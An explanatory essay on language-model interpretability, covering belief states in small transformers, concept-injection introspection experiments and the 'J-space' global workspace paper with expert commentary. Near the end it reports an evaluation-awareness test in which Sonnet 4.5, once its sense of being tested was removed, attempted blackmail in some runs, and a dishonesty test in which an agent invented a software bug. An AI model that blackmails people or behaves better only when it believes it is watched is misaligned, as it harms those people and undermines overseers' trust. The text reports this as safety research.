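The fractal came from a theory of ideal observers, and nobody would have guessed it from how transformers work, so finding it in the network's activity is strong evidence that the activity carries what an ideal observer would know. A less interesting explanation is that the map may have recovered only the network's forecast of the next symbol, which the network has to make anyway. This is possible if the forecast determines the belief state.

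To separate the two, we need different belief states that give the same forecast. Suppose there are three causes, under which the probability of a high tone is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. An observer who gives the first and third causes a 50% chance each forecasts a high tone with 50% probability, as does an observer who is certain of the second. If the cause doesn't switch, hearing a high tone raises the first observer's forecast to 68%, while the second's stays at 50%. Shai and colleagues also studied a process with this property and found that the network's activity did distinguish such states, though the information was spread over several layers. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how an attention layer does the updating. It carries out a restricted version because a transformer processes all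 the earlier symbols at once rather than one after another.

The free energy principle also assigns beliefs to things, including an alarm whose "belief" in a cat grew stronger when the cat came more often, although nothing in the alarm had changed. The transformer is a better candidate for having beliefs, because if the hidden process changed and we kept the same linear map, the network's belief states would be wrong until further training corrected them.

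Whether this is enough to speak of belief depends on what we require. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state of a language model a belief:

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| accuracy | the state is mostly right where the model should know the answer |
| coherence | states about related claims fit together, such as those about a claim and its negation |
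| uniformity | the model encodes truth in the same way across different subjects |
| use | the state makes a difference to what the model does |

The small transformers do well on accuracy. It is harder to credit them with coherence, because the method supplies part of it. If the three target probabilities always add up to 1, an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term gives estimates that also add up to 1, even when the activity is random. Uniformity hardly applies to a network with only one subject. Establishing use would require changing the activity and observing the output, not just reading out the belief state with a linear map. In the example with two causes, if the network uses the belief state, lowering the probability of A from 74% to 43% should lower the forecast of a high tone from 64% to 46%.

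The standards are harder to meet for large language models, which cover many subjects. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann tested *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect from a model's activity whether a sentence is true. Probes that worked on plain sentences failed on sentences containing "not", so they had not detected a state that encodes truth for both a claim and its negation.

"Belief state" is therefore a good name for what Shai and colleagues found, since they measured what the technical term means. "The network believes" suggests more, because a person can use one belief in many ways. Someone who believes that it will rain may take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or warn a neighbour. The small transformer uses its belief state only to predict the next symbol.

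### Asking a model about an inserted concept

People introspect when they notice what they are thinking without having to work it out from what they say or do. Language models produce sentences about their own thoughts, but they learned from text by people who describe theirs, so the sentences alone are poor evidence of introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that avoid this problem. The researcher puts something into the model's activity and so knows what a correct report would be. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first published the experiments in 2025.

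1. Record the model's activity just before it answers a request such as "Tell me about lightning", and subtract its average activity for many other words. What remains is a direction associated with lightning.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a "thought" into its activity, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the direction to the activity while the model processes the conversation. On control trials, add nothing.
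4. Check whether the answer reports an injected thought and names the right one.

In one trial, Lindsey inserted a direction representing text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. The model first reported what appeared to be an injected thought, then identified it. This order matters because an inserted direction can also make a model write about the corresponding concept, and the model could then infer the concept from its own text. A report that comes before any such text must come from inside the model.

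Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength, and that other models did worse. Lindsey warns that some details in the answers, such as a remark that the thought seemed "overly intense", may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged. He also says it isn't obvious how definitions of introspection from philosophy or cognitive science apply to a transformer.

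A model's reports of injected thoughts can be good evidence even if it detects only 20% of them, as long as false alarms are rare. Suppose that it reports a thought in 20 of 100 trials with an injection and in 1 of 100 without. When it reports a thought, it is right 20 times out of 21. When it reports none, it is right in only 99 of 179 trials, or 55%, so the absence of a report is almost no evidence that nothing was injected.

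Detecting a thought and naming it can also occur separately. Perhaps any unusual activity makes a "yes" more likely, and the inserted direction separately makes its own word more likely. Together these effects would produce a correct report without any general mechanism for monitoring thoughts. The follow-up *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore scores the two abilities separately. The model is told that half of the trials are controls, and another language model judges its answers for detection, for detection together with the right name, and for naming in trials where the model must name a concept whether or not it detected one.

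Human introspection covers much more than noticing unusual, artificially strong thoughts. It includes knowing why we chose something or how we solved a problem, and both people and models are often wrong about this. In earlier work from 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. Its internal activity showed one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. "Introspection" fits the injection experiments if it means a report that depends on the internal state it describes, but those experiments don't show that Claude's ordinary explanations of its reasoning are reliable.

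### Directions for words the model might say

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. We become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all the processors can read. We can then talk about it, reason with it, and use it for tasks we have never practised.

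Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, mostly in the model Sonnet 4.5. Since people can report what is in their workspace, the researchers began with activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word. Let h be the residual stream at some layer. A small change in h changes the final layer, both at the same piece of text and at later ones. Averaged over positions and over 1,000 stretches of text, this effect is a table of numbers,

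J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the network's final layer into a score for each word gives one direction in h for every word, or part of a word, in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because a direction could promote "lightning" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. The researchers call the method the *Jacobian lens*. They call the states built from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, the *J-space*. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the network's activity.

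The researchers defined the J-space in a way that guaranteed some connection with speech. They were more surprised to find that it carries steps of reasoning that the model never puts into words. For example, Claude answers "8" to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer changed to "6".

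On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the two answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the animal swap does not work merely because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

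To test whether one stored concept serves many purposes, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. All three answers changed to the ones for China. But only 76 of 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers worked, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had hardly shown up in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

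The theory also predicts that practised tasks can be done without using the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke its lines in the right place while the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

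### Layers, capacity and broadcast

These experiments concern what the J-space does. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for three structural features that a workspace should have.

The first is a place in the middle of the processing. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the word that the model is about to produce. In between, it shows more abstract content that often stays the same from one word to the next. The early noise might mean only that the lens fails in those layers, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't use it. They fed the network a mixture of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other. Neuroscientists call a similar sudden transition in the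 brain *ignition* and regard it as a mark of conscious perception.

The second feature is limited capacity. About 25 directions are active at once, but many of them belong to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read showed up in the lens at any moment, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 showed up after it had read only the first few. It was evidently holding the category rather than the individual items.

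The third is broadcast. The units in the next layer amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies them from one piece of text to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that do this best, the model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off other heads.

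Switching off those heads affected the injected thoughts much more, cutting the rate at which the model named an inserted concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off other heads didn't lower it. The researchers also split each concept's direction into the part inside the J-space, which carried about 6% or 7% of its variance, and the rest. The J-space part led to a correct report nearly as often as the lens direction itself, while the rest seldom did, even at several times the strength.

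This reveals more about the mechanism than the success rates did, but it is evidence about how the model names a thought, not how it detects one. In this version of the task, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, a claim to have detected a thought. When they did this without injecting anything, the most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. The claim that somebody had injected a thought was therefore false, but the answer still drew on something in the model's own activity.

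### A set, a stream or a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the functions of a global workspace and some of its structure. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and they don't claim to have found separate specialised processors. A transformer's single pass from input to output also has no direct counterpart to the brain's loops, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The lens misses concepts that have no one-word name, and some of its readings make no sense.

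Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory. They call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In their view, being conscious of something is the same as having it enter the workspace, so "conscious" describes a kind of function that a machine could have. They still see large differences between Claude and people, including that Claude has no body and no lasting memories of its conversations. They also note that human working memory is usually thought to hold only three or four items.

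Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims that the word "workspace" runs together:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has.
- The stream has the structure that the theory describes, including separate modules that all receive its contents.

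Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong but are not yet convinced of the second. The lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so we should expect those directions to be unusually influential, even if each works in its own way. They would like to see evidence of attention heads that faithfully copy nearly everything in the J-space and little else. They also point out that the lens may miss many concepts in the real workspace, if there is one, in which case the workspace's capacity is larger than it looks.

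The swaps seem to show that certain representations serve both report and reasoning. The case for a single system behind them rests on averages over many directions, which a collection of separate mechanisms could also produce.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, prefers to speak of a "cognitive space" or working memory. He considers the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting of the paper's claims and doesn't judge it. He reports that his team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. But on some of the prompts he looked at there, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the suspicion about "spider" and "8" remains open for those prompts. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also repeats a small example on an open model, and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude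 has subjective experiences.

### Does the borrowed word earn its keep?

The argument for using the word "workspace" is that it helped researchers decide what to look for. Dehaene and Naccache suggested further tests based on research on people, and Anthropic tried several while the paper was still in draft. In one test, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". People seem to need to be aware of the first event to link it to a second across a gap. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with long gaps but not those without a gap.

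In another test, the model read a passage that implied France without mentioning it and had to name a different country. Removing the direction for "France" from early workspace layers made the model fail at this about five times as often, but it could still name France when asked to. Researchers would probably not have thought of either experiment if they had used a neutral label such as G0034.

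Gurnee and colleagues derived a training method from the same account. If silent reasoning uses directions for words the model might say, then changing what the model would say when asked to reflect should change what it does when nobody asks. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers to questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", then tested it without asking any such questions. On transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. In a second test, which involved deceptive role-play, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

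But Nanda reaches many of the same expectations without mentioning consciousness. A model that answers a question in two steps must store the first step's result somewhere. If many later steps might need that result, it is efficient to store it in one standard form, just as programmers use a common format to share data between parts of a program. A result that only one later step uses doesn't need the standard form. This account predicts the swaps, and also that practised tasks can bypass the J-space. It also fits the training result, provided the standard form corresponds to words.

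A strict capacity limit and a sudden ignition would favour the workspace theory, because a standard format requires neither. The evidence for both is mixed. The model did only moderately worse at mental arithmetic when asked to hold a concept in mind at the same time. The sharp switch between two countries appeared in the network's activity as a whole and was only somewhat quicker in the J-space. Other researchers have found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of transformers, so these may be unrelated to a workspace.

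The case for neutral terms is that descriptions of a finding get stronger as they are retold. The paper reports that removing the J-space barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment and grammar judgements, but badly damaged translation, summaries and multi-step reasoning that the model did without writing out the steps. It hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working. In a summary for a general audience, Anthropic writes that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". But working through a mathematics problem in writing is surely one of those functions, and the model could still largely do it.

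Neutral terms also have a drawback, because people who check models for dangerous behaviour need to describe what they find. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it both a reason and an opportunity to blackmail someone, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model stated in its written reasoning that the situation was a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Researchers can fairly describe the state they removed as "the model recognised that it was being tested", because removing it changed both what the model wrote about the situation and what it did. But the result does not support the stronger claim that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests, since it did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs.

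The choice of words matters most when the subject is experience. Gurnee and colleagues asked several Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness while part of the J-space was missing. The models still wrote fluently, but in a flat, mechanical style with far fewer words for feelings. The same thing happened when they described another person's experience, such as that of someone opening a letter from a friend who had been silent for years, and when they wrote about experience in invented stories. The simplest explanation is that the models had lost some of what they need to write about anyone's experience. Someone who thinks of the J-space as the seat of conscious access might take the flat self-narration as a sign that the model's inner life had been dimmed, but the equally flat description of the person with the letter doesn't imply that this person had lost an inner life.
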